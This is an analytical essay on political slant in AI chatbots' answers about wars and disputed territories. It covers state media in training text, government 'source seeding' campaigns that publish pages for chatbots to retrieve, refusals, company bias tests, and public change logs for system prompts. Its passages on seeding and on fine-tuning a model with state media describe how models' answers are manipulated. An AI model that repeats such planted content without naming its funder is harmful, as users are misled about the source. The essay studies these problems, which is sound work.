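Steinert and Kazenwadel published this in November 2024, so the 34% figure comes from an older ChatGPT. Current models search the web more often and may do better. Still, an airstrike killed a particular number of people, so when ChatGPT gives different numbers in two languages, at least one is wrong. The study doesn't show that the Arabic number was wrong, because ChatGPT may have undercounted in Hebrew. Averaging the two figures would make a company's answers consistent but no more accurate.

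### State media in the training text

Differences like these could come from the text that models are trained on. Waight and colleagues provide the best evidence that governments influence that text, though they studied how models describe governments, not wars. They searched CulturaX, a large open collection of training text, for passages that match news the Chinese state scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language ones. The share was higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, reaching 24% in some cases.

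To test whether such text changes answers, they further trained Meta's open model Llama-2-13b on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Some of the effect carried over to other languages, particularly those with similar writing systems.

The experiment couldn't be repeated on commercial models because their training text is secret, but their answers could be compared. Nine annotators, who did not know which answer was which, judged the answer to a Chinese prompt more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also described governments more favourably in the national language where the press was less free. The 37-country result is only a correlation, and the experiment used an old model, Llama-2-13b. The case is still fairly strong, because the experiment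 identifies a cause and the commercial models behave as that cause would predict.

The researchers worry about state media's influence on AI models even without evidence that governments intended it, because training "severs information and opinion from their source" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*). Someone reading an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua can see who published it, but someone reading a chatbot's answer can't see that Xinhua influenced it.

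The mix of text can also change without anyone intending it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* divides state media into independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose content a government controls. In English web collections used for training, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent jump came after publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages, because independent broadcasters did this far more than controlled ones. The researchers applied 2025 labels to every year, but with 2022 labels the share still rose from 33% to 82%.

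State media of both kinds make up only 0.2–0.6% of the English pages, so the change may have little effect on answers in English. Smaller languages are more exposed, since state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and over half of those state media pages come from controlled outlets.

For Chinese, the share is 0.2%, much lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two studies used different collections, and one counted pages on the outlets' own sites while the other looked for matching text anywhere. State news probably reaches models through sites that reprint it, too, so a company that blocked only the official sites would miss much of it.

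The same researchers tested how retrieving state media affects models' answers about disputed territories. They compared four older models' English answers with Wikipedia. Retrieving state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 combinations of model and sources, and raised it in only 2. Agreement was lowest when the models could draw on the state media of every country that claimed the territory, although their answers then varied less between languages. Wikipedia can be wrong about sovereignty, but the result suggests that giving a model both governments' accounts may not make it neutral.

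### Source seeding

Source seeding means publishing pages to influence what models learn or retrieve. Retrieval is faster, since a chatbot can find a new page within days. It works best on questions that few other pages answer, because the model then has little else to use. Influencing a model through training takes months, and a campaign's pages are mixed with billions of others. Waight and colleagues trained Llama-2-13b on 6,400 articles in concentrated form, so their experiment doesn't show that the same number of articles on the open web would change a commercial model's answers.

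The pro-Kremlin Pravda network is the best-known suspected case. Its sites attract few human readers, so researchers have inferred that they are meant for machines. Nobody has published a contract or an order that proves this.

Estimates of the network's effect differ widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Later that year Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that only 5% of the answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation and 8% mentioned the network's sites. The chatbots mostly cited those sites when reliable outlets had written little about the question. Both results may be right, because NewsGuard chose claims that the network was spreading and worded some of its prompts as if they were true. The network seems to have a modest effect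 on answers to ordinary questions and a larger one on answers to obscure or leading questions.

There is better evidence of intent for Israel's campaigns, because American law requires firms that do publicity for foreign governments to file their contracts with the Justice Department. Israel's foreign ministry hired Clock Tower X, a firm led by Brad Parscale, a former manager of Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, in August 2025 through the French public relations firm Havas Media, according to Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026). The contract was worth $6 million at first and later $9 million. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of US military interventions, found that it includes "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

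Clock Tower X's websites published hundreds of pages of articles within weeks of the start of the Iran war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*. The sites look independent at first glance, but all of them state that the firm runs them on behalf of Israel.

Such articles can influence a chatbot's answer without stating anything false. *Examining Claims of a Food Blockade in Gaza* (2026), which Clock Tower X filed in July, asks readers to consider the claim of a total blockade "alongside Israel's stated position" that humanitarian supplies should reach civilians. Israel does say this, but if a chatbot retrieved five such pages and one UN report, Israel's position could take up most of the answer.

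The public figures may overstate how much money goes into changing what AI says. A June filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists $4.5 million a month for digital advertising from April to October, or $31.5 million in total, but it describes a campaign against antisemitism and doesn't mention chatbots. The Quincy Institute, the think tank that publishes Responsible Statecraft, puts Israel's registered spending on influence in the United States at over $100 million since 2023, most of which could have gone to ordinary publicity.

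A second campaign uses the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a think tank created by the New York advertising firm Piro. The institute's articles belong to a $100,000 project, separate from the $900,000 video project for Israel's government advertising agency covered in Piro's first filing, on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026). That filing does not mention AI. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) reports that the articles have no named authors and that many titles are questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?". 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* counts more than 100 articles in under a month and describes them as written by AI.

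Some pages imitate research. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026), for example, calls itself a "first-party study" of how popular videos describe the conflict. A model might well use a page like that rather than an opinion article.

Piro's contract doesn't state that the aim is to influence AI. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the work puts "accurate, sourced facts into the public record". But Responsible Statecraft points out that Rosenberg had also advertised on LinkedIn that Piro could influence chatbots. That and the titles make the aim fairly clear, though the evidence is weaker than for Clock Tower X.

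The evidence of an effect is mixed. Piro tested ChatGPT and other chatbots and found that they drew on the institute's articles, but Piro sells this service and benefits from reporting success. Novara asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity similar questions, and none used the institute as a source. Reporters at The Jerusalem Post then found that Perplexity relied heavily on the institute when they asked, "Is the IDF the most moral army?" One of the institute's titles is almost identical to that question, so this may be another case of a chatbot using the only close match it could find.

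Responsible Statecraft also describes an investigation by the news site Drop Site, which found that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini in particular had absorbed material from Israeli-funded sites. Other chatbots often cited the sites without telling users who paid for them. These tests show that some chatbots use the pages, but showing that the pages changed an answer would require asking the same question with the pages blocked and comparing the results.

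Israel's campaigns are better documented than Russia's partly because Israel works through American firms that must file their contracts. Other governments may be running similar campaigns without leaving a public record.

### Declining to answer

If any answer might be slanted, a company could decide that its model should give none. The case for this is strongest in the first hours after an attack. On 17 October 2023, an explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City killed many people. News outlets around the world quickly reported the Gaza health ministry's statement that an Israeli airstrike had killed about 500. Israel blamed a misfired Palestinian rocket. Human Rights Watch concluded the next month that the evidence pointed to a rocket of the kind Palestinian armed groups use, though it called for a full investigation. A chatbot that summarized the first night's headlines would have repeated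 the ministry's claim to users and might never have had the chance to correct it.

Users who get a refusal at least know that they haven't learned anything, whereas a confident mistake looks just like a correct answer. But the uncertainty about the al-Ahli explosion was only a reason to withhold a verdict on who caused it. A chatbot could still have told users that night that an explosion had happened, what each side claimed, and that nobody independent had verified either account.

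Silence also tends to help whoever already controls the territory. Someone who asks whether Crimea is part of Russia and gets no answer may turn to an online map, many of which use a database that lists Russia as the sovereign. The side in control can also prolong the silence. For most of the war, Israel has kept foreign journalists from entering Gaza independently. If a company lets its model discuss an event only after independent verification, an army can prevent that discussion by keeping investigators out.

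Sending users to a search engine instead of answering, as Google did, favours whoever ranks highest in the results. Clock Tower X's contract also pays for monthly "search engine optimization campaigns", so a chatbot that declines to answer a question about Gaza may send the user to pages that Israel paid for.

However, a page of search results names several publishers, and users can compare them more easily than they can check a single paragraph from a chatbot against other sources. This makes it easier to defend Google's decision to show news articles without an AI summary for the latest events in Iran. It is unclear which option leaves people better informed, because the studies described so far count refusals but don't track what users read next.

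One-sided refusals are much harder to defend. When Gemini would locate Tel Aviv but not Gaza, a need for verification could not explain the refusal, because nobody disputes where Gaza is. Any refusal withholds information, but a one-sided refusal also implies that something is doubtful about that side's territory or people. It gives people on that side good reason to distrust the model's other answers, even if the cause was a badly chosen list of words.

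But ending refusals doesn't guarantee a fair answer. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) examined 21,708 responses from models that process images as well as text. Explicit refusals made up 4.1% of the responses, while 10.9% framed the subject as the Chinese state would. Refusals were slightly rarer with Chinese prompts than with English ones, but state-aligned framing rose from about 6% in English to about 16% in Chinese. A company that measured neutrality by counting refusals would have judged the models slightly more neutral in Chinese.

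### What a company may correct

The evidence gives a company good reason to correct differences between languages in what its AI says about events and legal findings. In both Arabic and Hebrew, ChatGPT should give the same death toll for an airstrike, name the same source and mention the same doubts. If the sources disagree, it should give the same range in both languages. The company can make this correction without deciding which side deserves sympathy.

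It gives much less guidance on judgements. Chupilkin's results don't show whether −70 or −45 is the right balance, so they can't justify making the Russian answers match the Ukrainian ones or the reverse. A company could reasonably make sure users in both languages see the same arguments about sanctions or NATO, but it should not pick a score and adjust the model to produce it.

Telling a model to be fair may not work either. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, asked models to choose between two countries' accounts of historical events. GPT-4o-mini chose the American account over the Chinese one 81% of the time. With an added line asking for an unbiased answer, it did so 83% of the time. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, it chose the Chinese account 95% of the time. The study covers older models and past conflicts, but its results suggest that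 a short instruction can add a slant more easily than it can remove one. A company therefore has to test a correction in several languages before assuming it worked.

For seeded sources, the justified correction is to restore the information that the chatbot dropped. If its answer relies on a site that Israel pays for, the chatbot should disclose the funding, as the site itself does. A company can go further and block a network that hides who runs it, as long as the reason is the deception and the same rule applies to every government, including Ukraine's and the company's own. Removing all state media would be a mistake, because it would exclude the BBC along with the Russian outlet RT and leave the model less able to explain what a government at war claims. Even a ban limited to state-controlled outlets would remove about a tenth of the Uyghur text.

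A company still has to justify each particular change. No model is neutral, so if that were enough to justify a change, it would justify any change, including xAI's instruction to Grok to assume that the media are biased. If a company finds that its model gives two different death tolls for the same airstrike, it has found an error. But if it finds only that the model is more critical of NATO than its executives are, that is a disagreement, and the test gives the company no additional right to settle it.

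## Whether a correction can be told from a partisan change

Suppose a company changes its AI's description of the Golan Heights from "occupied" to "disputed" and calls this a correction. Outsiders can't tell from the new answer alone whether the company fixed an error or favoured Israel. They have to compare it with, for example, how the AI treats the other side or describes similar territories. They can also ask whether the company would have made a change for the same reason if it had hurt Israel.

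### How companies test for political bias

In a paired-prompt test, the tester gives a model matched requests from opposite sides and compares the responses. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, such as Democratic and Republican health policies. A model is even-handed if it helps both sides with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

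Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considered the top four about equal. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models being tested, also did the grading. Anthropic checked its grades against GPT-5's, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. But this agreement doesn't show that the grades were correct. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A response that politely avoided a question about Gaza could pass in the same way.

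OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving the model's own opinion, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. On a scale where 0 is unbiased and 1 is very biased, the worst scores of two older models, GPT-4o and o3, were 0.107 and 0.138. GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower.

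OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the estimate is weak evidence about ChatGPT's answers on Gaza.

Both companies built their tests mainly around American politics. OpenAI took many of its topics from US party platforms, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not assess international politics. The timing may help explain this focus. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its results while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

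The companies still rely on these tests. Tokenfeed reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on even-handedness. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which the company updated in October, refers readers to the 2025 evaluation and gives no new scores.

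### When equal treatment is false balance

Equal treatment can be a mistake when the subject is a war, though it is a reasonable aim for an argument about taxes. Suppose one user wants help arguing that Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha, and another wants help arguing that Ukraine staged the killings. An accurate model can offer strong evidence for the first claim and almost none for the second, so it would probably get a low score for even-handedness. To raise the score, the company would have to weaken the true account or invent support for the false one. Either change would create false balance, presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals.

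Questions of legal status raise the same problem. One of Chupilkin's pairs sets Russia's historical ties to Crimea against Ukraine's internationally recognized borders. International law gives recognized borders far more weight, so a model that agreed equally with both might look neutral without reflecting the law.

Models can be too balanced even about basic rights. For *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Fisher, Appel and colleagues turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 questions that they thought a model should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 69% of them and avoided another 17%. GPT-4o answered 65% directly. Both models are old, and GPT-4o classified the responses, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

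A test for wars would need a different standard for each kind of question. For events, the tester should check whether the model requires the same quality of evidence before it blames either army, not whether it blames them equally often. For legal status, the model should apply the same legal rule to both sides. For judgements, such as whether sanctions are fair, equal treatment is a good standard. The tester would also have to ask questions in both sides' languages. Web search, which OpenAI left out of its evaluation, would have to be on because a model usually learns about a recent strike by searching.

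### Swapping the countries

One way to avoid false balance is to invent the events. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) uses 61 scenarios about war crimes, genocide and other violations of international law. Each has two versions that differ only in which country is the aggressor and which is the target. The events are fictional, so a model has no factual reason to treat the two versions differently.

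Seven open models classified the aggressor's actions under international law, rated their severity and defended each side. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the difference between each pair of answers from 0 to 15. Rewording only the opening line of a prompt gave an average score of 2.54, while swapping the countries' names gave 3.78 for countries in conflict or political tension. About two thirds of the difference was therefore ordinary inconsistency, and the names added 1.24 points. They added only 0.57 for fictional countries and peaceful pairs such as France and Germany. The scores were highest for China and Taiwan, Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Palestine.

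However, some of this unequal treatment may come from factual knowledge rather than favouritism. In 22% of the pairs about countries in conflict or tension, the Chinese model Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise of only one version, for example on the grounds that the events had not happened. A model that has learned which country invaded the other may treat one version as plausible and the reverse as absurd. Abboud and colleagues call this the "accuracy channel". When they told Qwen3.5-122B to accept the stated facts, its score fell by about one point. A company that trained a model until the gap disappeared might remove a prejudice, but it might also make the model less likely to correct a user who has confused the invader with the invaded.

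Salnikov and colleagues tried something similar with real history by swapping the country labels on American and Chinese accounts of the same events. Llama 4 Maverick classified both accounts as wrong or misleading in 26% of cases with the correct labels and 76% with the labels swapped. For Qwen2.5 72B, the share rose from 0% to 67%. Only the labels changed, so they affected the verdicts. But the swapped labels were also incorrect, and the models may have been responding to that error.

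### One rule for four territories

Another test is to apply a company's rule for one dispute to similar ones. Crimea, the Golan Heights, Western Sahara and Northern Cyprus are useful cases because different rules lead to different answers.

| Territory | Who controls it | Whose claim the United States recognizes | Position of UN bodies and the ICJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea | Russia | Ukraine's | Part of Ukraine, according to the General Assembly |
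| Golan Heights | Israel, for the most part | Israel's, since 2019 | Occupied Syrian territory |
| Western Sahara | Morocco, for the most part | Morocco's, since 2020 | Status unsettled; its people have a right to self-determination |
| Northern Cyprus | A Turkish Cypriot administration, with Turkish troops | The Republic of Cyprus's | Part of the Republic of Cyprus |

An American company's AI might say that Crimea belongs to Ukraine and Northern Cyprus to Cyprus, but that the Golan Heights belong to Israel and Western Sahara to Morocco. These answers would look inconsistent under international law, but they would all match US policy. President Trump recognized Israel's claim to the Golan in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020, when Morocco agreed to establish relations with Israel. A company that treated these decisions as settling ownership would be letting its home government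 choose its AI's answers.

A match with US policy wouldn't prove that the company deferred to Washington, because the model could have learned the wording from American sources. There is also evidence that American models don't simply copy their government's positions. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) had four models take positions on UN resolutions, including 2,104 that the United States opposed and that China and Russia or the Soviet Union supported. GPT-5 supported 96% of these, Gemini 83% and Claude Sonnet 65%, while the Chinese model DeepSeek supported 36%. All four supported a resolution about the natural resources of people in the Golan. But a model that supports a resolution about people's rights might not take the same side when a user asks whose territory the Golan is.

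Existing studies don't always ask the same question about each place. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) includes "Who owns Crimea?", but for the South China Sea it asks whether China's position is justified. A model could answer these differently without contradicting itself, because one is about ownership and the other about justification. A like-cases test would need to use the same questions for all four territories.

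Some legal differences between the territories justify different wording. Crimea and the Golan are the closest pair, since in both, a state took land from a recognized neighbour and extended its own law there. Israel argues that it captured the Golan in a defensive war, whereas Ukraine had not attacked Russia. Most international lawyers don't think self-defence gives a state the right to keep conquered land. A company that accepted Israel's argument would have to accept the same argument from every state that gained territory in a war it hadn't started.

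Western Sahara was a Spanish colony, so it has no earlier sovereign comparable to Ukraine in Crimea, and an AI shouldn't name an owner just to make its answers on the two territories match. Turkey recognizes Northern Cyprus as a separate state, which no other government does, and has not annexed it. An AI can therefore write "annexed" about Crimea and not about Northern Cyprus without favouring Turkey.

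A good lawyer can find a difference between almost any two territories, which weakens this test. A difference is more convincing if the company named it before knowing which side would benefit, and if the company also applies it when it helps the other side. Consistency isn't enough either, because an AI that always named whoever controls a territory would treat all four cases alike and reward every successful occupation.

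### Whether the reason works in both directions

A third test is whether the company's stated reason for a change would have led to the same change if that change had hurt the other side instead. Two invented changes, both about a war between countries A and B, illustrate this.

In the first case, an AI tells users that A and B blame each other for shelling a market. An international court then finds that A's army fired the shells. The company changes the answer to report the ruling and A's denial, citing the ruling as its reason. The change passes the test because the same reason would have required the opposite change if the court had blamed B.

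Outsiders should still check the timing and wording of the change. If the company reported this ruling within a day but took four months to report an earlier one against B, the ruling explains why the content changed but not why the company acted faster this time. If the company also replaced "shelling" with "massacre", a word the court did not use, the ruling doesn't justify the new word.

In the second adjustment, the AI uses "occupied" for a border region that B controls and A claims. B's embassy complains, and the company changes the word to "disputed", explaining that it has responded to feedback. A's embassy could complain about "disputed" the next day, and the same reason would then require the company to change it back. This adjustment fails because the wording would depend on which embassy had complained last.

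The change might pass if B's embassy had sent a valid treaty in which A gave up the region. The treaty would then be the reason for the change, and the company should have made the same change if a student had sent the treaty.

The main difficulty is that nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intent, as Fisher and colleagues point out. A company can also choose an impartial-sounding rule because it knows whom the rule will help. For example, the rule "Rely only on bodies whose members are all democracies" names no country, but it would exclude the UN General Assembly and help any democracy that the Assembly often criticizes.

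A company could reduce this risk by hiding the countries' names from the people who review a change. When Abboud and colleagues hid the names from their AI judge, its scores barely changed, so a reviewer can work without them, at least for invented scenarios. Human reviewers would probably recognize a famous war anyway. In that case, the company could ask a second group to review the same change with the countries swapped.

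The same question can expose a badly written rule before anyone uses it. *Jais 2* (2026), about a family of Arabic-centred models, includes instructions for creating training examples about sovereignty disputes. The instructions call for balance but also tell the model to "fairly represent the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims". Most such disputes involve at least two countries, and "the country" doesn't specify whose claims the model should represent. Changing the wording to "each country's claims" would make the rule apply equally to every country in the dispute.

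### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI can be completely neutral. Moderate views are also political views, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Even a commitment to tolerance puts some values ahead of others, and silence isn't neutral either. There are also technical obstacles, since a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer to a particular user.

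Following Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways companies can approximate it. For a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present every reasonable view, or label its own bias. Across all its answers, a company can treat every user alike, match each user's views, or disclose the model's general leanings. The eighth relies on users having many AIs with different biases.

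Some of these approaches suit wars better than others. Matching each user's views would give supporters of Russia and Ukraine different accounts of the same war. Treating users alike prevents this, but everyone could still get the same biased answer. Presenting every reasonable view helps with moral questions, but Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that it can produce false balance.

One objection, which they discuss themselves, is that a decision can have a neutral justification without having neutral effects. Reporting a court ruling against Russia helps Ukraine, but the reason for reporting it need not involve any preference for Ukraine. This kind of neutrality is easier to achieve, and it is what the reasons test checks for. The argument that neutrality is impossible is also much stronger for judgements, such as whether sanctions are fair, than for events.

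Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define Stray's earlier idea of equal approval more exactly in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They consider an answer neutral if no other answer could raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, and if the two sides' approval is as equal as possible. They argue that neutrality is meant to keep the trust of both sides.

### What opposed users consider fair

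Stray and colleagues tested their definition with 7,434 Americans on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. Participants stated their own position and rated AI responses without knowing which model had written them. In the table, 0 means everyone on that side strongly disapproved, and 1 means everyone strongly approved.

| Response | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
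|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People liked the balanced answer almost as much as one that took their side, so those who disagreed about an issue could still agree on an answer. Equal approval from both sides isn't enough, though. Grok's usual answers were about equally popular with both sides but less popular than the balanced ones.

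The results also suggest caution about the companies' own scores. Claude models score around 95% on Anthropic's test, yet liberals approved of Claude's usual answers more than conservatives did. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) cites a Stanford study in which more than 10,000 Republicans and Democrats perceived all 24 models tested as leaning liberal. A high score from an AI grader doesn't mean people on both sides will find the answers fair, though these studies don't refute Anthropic's figures, because they used different models and questions.

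Stray and colleagues criticize the companies for not using human ratings and for defining terms like "balance" and "bias" loosely. They also call the companies' methods opaque, but that criticism is less fair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions.

It is unclear whether the study's result would hold for a war. Its questions were deliberately about values rather than facts, and all its participants were American. Even then, some participants objected to hearing the other side. One wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Someone whose family had survived a massacre would have a much stronger reason to reject a paragraph that defended the army responsible.

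In a 1985 study, the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same American television news reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinian refugees in Beirut. Each group thought the reports were biased against its own side. An accurate answer about Gaza might get the same reaction, and a false one can also anger everyone, so a company shouldn't take complaints from both sides as proof that its AI is wrong or that it is fair.

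## Whether outsiders can check what was changed

An outsider needs the old answer, the new answer and the company's reason for the change to judge whether the company corrected an answer or favoured a side. Usually only the new answer is available. The company could supply the other two in a change log, which is a dated public record of what it changed and why. The log would be most useful if it covered stance policies, the company's rules for particular disputed questions, because one rule can affect thousands of differently worded answers.

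### What a stance policy would record

Several published proposals cover parts of such a record. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for makers of the most powerful models, has companies keep a changelog of how and why they updated their risk reports, with a version number and a date. Chan, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, proposes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers publish test results for every behaviour in their rules, before and after release, and describe serious violations and what they did about them. The Oversight Board's recommendations would add the government requests behind a change, and Daniels and Sabin's conditions would add relevant reasons for the change and a way to appeal it.

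No company or regulator seems to have combined these parts into a rule for a disputed territory. The example below does so for the Golan Heights. It adds an expiry date, requests from people outside government, and results by language, which none of those proposals specifies. The company, its dates and its test results are invented, but the history and the UN resolution are real.

| Field | Specimen entry |
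|---|---|
| Question covered | Whose territory the Golan Heights are, and what to call them |
| Rule | Write "the Israeli-occupied Golan Heights" at first mention. If the user asks about legal status, add that Israel captured the area from Syria in 1967, has applied its own law there since 1981 and rejects the word "occupied", and that the United States recognized Israel's claim in 2019. If the user asks who should have it, give both sides' arguments. |
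| Reasons and sources | Security Council resolution 497 (1981) declared Israel's extension of its law "null and void". The company writes "occupied" wherever a state holds land it took by force and a principal UN body has rejected its claim. The same rule covers Crimea. |
| Means | Fine-tuning, plus one line in the system prompt |
| Requested by | The company's own staff, after tests found different answers in Hebrew and Arabic. Syria's UN mission had asked for "occupied" and an Israeli embassy for "disputed". The log links to both letters. |
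| Approved by | The head of model policy and two outside lawyers, whose names the auditor holds |
| Countries affected | All, with no local exceptions |
| Start and expiry | 1 March 2027 to 1 March 2028, or earlier if a treaty or a new ruling changes the area's status |
| Test results | Share of answers using "occupied" at first mention, before and after: English 64% and 97%, Hebrew 41% and 96%, Arabic 90% and 98%. The company asked 100 differently worded questions per language and version, and found no significant change for Crimea or Northern Cyprus. |
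| Appeal | Anyone may submit new evidence or a new argument. An outside panel replies publicly within 30 days and can reverse the rule. |

The company commits itself to a general rule in the reasons field, so a reader who suspects favouritism can compare the entry with the one for Crimea. The list of requests shows whether the company adopted an embassy's wording, and whether it had any other reason to. The means field matters to auditors because a line in a prompt and fine-tuning leave different traces.

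A company could still lie, for example by changing a word to please a ministry and attributing the change to its own staff. But a whistleblower or regulator could contradict a specific false entry, which they couldn't do when Google stayed silent about Bard.

### What the companies' own records leave out

xAI has the closest thing to a public log. After the "white genocide" edit of May 2025, it promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and every edit gets a date. IT-Online quotes its invitation to the public to "give feedback to every prompt change". xAI also promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock, and extra checks so that no employee could change a prompt without review.

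Two months later, Willison found that a line was missing from the earlier prompts xAI had published. The line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and xAI had partly blamed it for Grok's antisemitic posts. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison urged it to automate publication. The omission also limits tests that replay old prompts, including The New York Times's, because outsiders can't replay a prompt that xAI never published.

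The promised review is even harder to check. Outsiders can see on GitHub that the text changed, but that doesn't prove a second employee approved the change before Grok received it. Chan notes that xAI's risk management framework of 20 August 2025 described no measures against unauthorized prompt changes. xAI may have had such measures and left them out, but outsiders could not tell from that document, which came three months after the promise.

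Anthropic also publishes dated system prompts, but not the versions it uses when web search is on. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Someone asking about last night's strike needs web search, so the public can't read the prompt behind the answers most likely to need checking.

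Other companies disclose less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no disclosure of system prompts by OpenAI or Google for their leading systems, or by Meta or DeepSeek for the services they host themselves (*Indicator System Prompt Transparency*, 2025). OpenAI and Google still had not released their prompts by March 2026 (Chan, *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026).

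OpenAI keeps release notes, which mention some prompt changes without giving their text. An entry for 22 January 2026 describes a system prompt update as making the model more conversational. The notes can also come late. On 4 February OpenAI explained that it had reduced one model's thinking time on 10 January, and had reduced another setting by mistake. Anyone comparing that model's answers in January could have noticed a difference and found no entry to explain it.

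The dated versions of OpenAI's Model Spec let outsiders easily see when a published rule changed, but not when ChatGPT's behaviour did. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe how it intends its models to behave up to three months ahead, and training can fail to produce the behaviour a rule describes.

OpenAI's tests narrow this gap a little. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) released 596 prompts that test 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. The tests average fewer than three prompts per clause, and Guo and Wolfe call the result a "low-resolution view". A model could score 89% and still break the objectivity rule whenever someone asked about Gaza. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers, although OpenAI's researchers checked the grading instructions against human judgements.

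In *SpecEval*, an outside audit, GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's rules overall but lower on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation, so an average can mislead. The audit is a useful check on a company's own tests, but like them it covers only behaviour that a published rule describes.

Google counts official requests to remove content and gives examples by country, while OpenAI and Anthropic report government requests for users' data. If a ministry asked for a softer description of an air strike, its request might not appear in any of these counts because it would fit neither category.

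Even a complete archive of prompts wouldn't show changes made by fine-tuning, by filters or by lists of preferred or blocked sites. Users would also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, because they can't tell. People sometimes get a chatbot to repeat its instructions, but the result may be incomplete or partly made up.

Chan suggests a stronger check called hardware-signed attestation. A secure chip in the company's data centre would sign a digital fingerprint of the prompt in use, and outsiders would compare this with the fingerprint of the published text. Changing a single word would produce a mismatch. In principle, the same technique could show that a company had replaced a model's weights, but not what it had trained the new ones to do. Chan warns that attestation might slow the system down, and mentions it as something companies could commit to in future.

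### What European regulators can see

The EU's code gives regulators much more information than the public gets. A company that signs it must send the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a report describing how its model should behave, including the system prompt and the topics on which the model should refuse instructions. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Chan argues that the company must supply the prompts for all its own products that use the model. On that reading, Anthropic would have to submit the web search versions of its prompts, which it keeps from the public.

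The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also requires companies to update a report before releasing some deliberate changes, and normally to give the AI Office access to it within five business days of its approval. This duty applies only when a change materially undermines the company's case that the model's "systemic risks" are acceptable, so the reports can't replace the missing change log. The code names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

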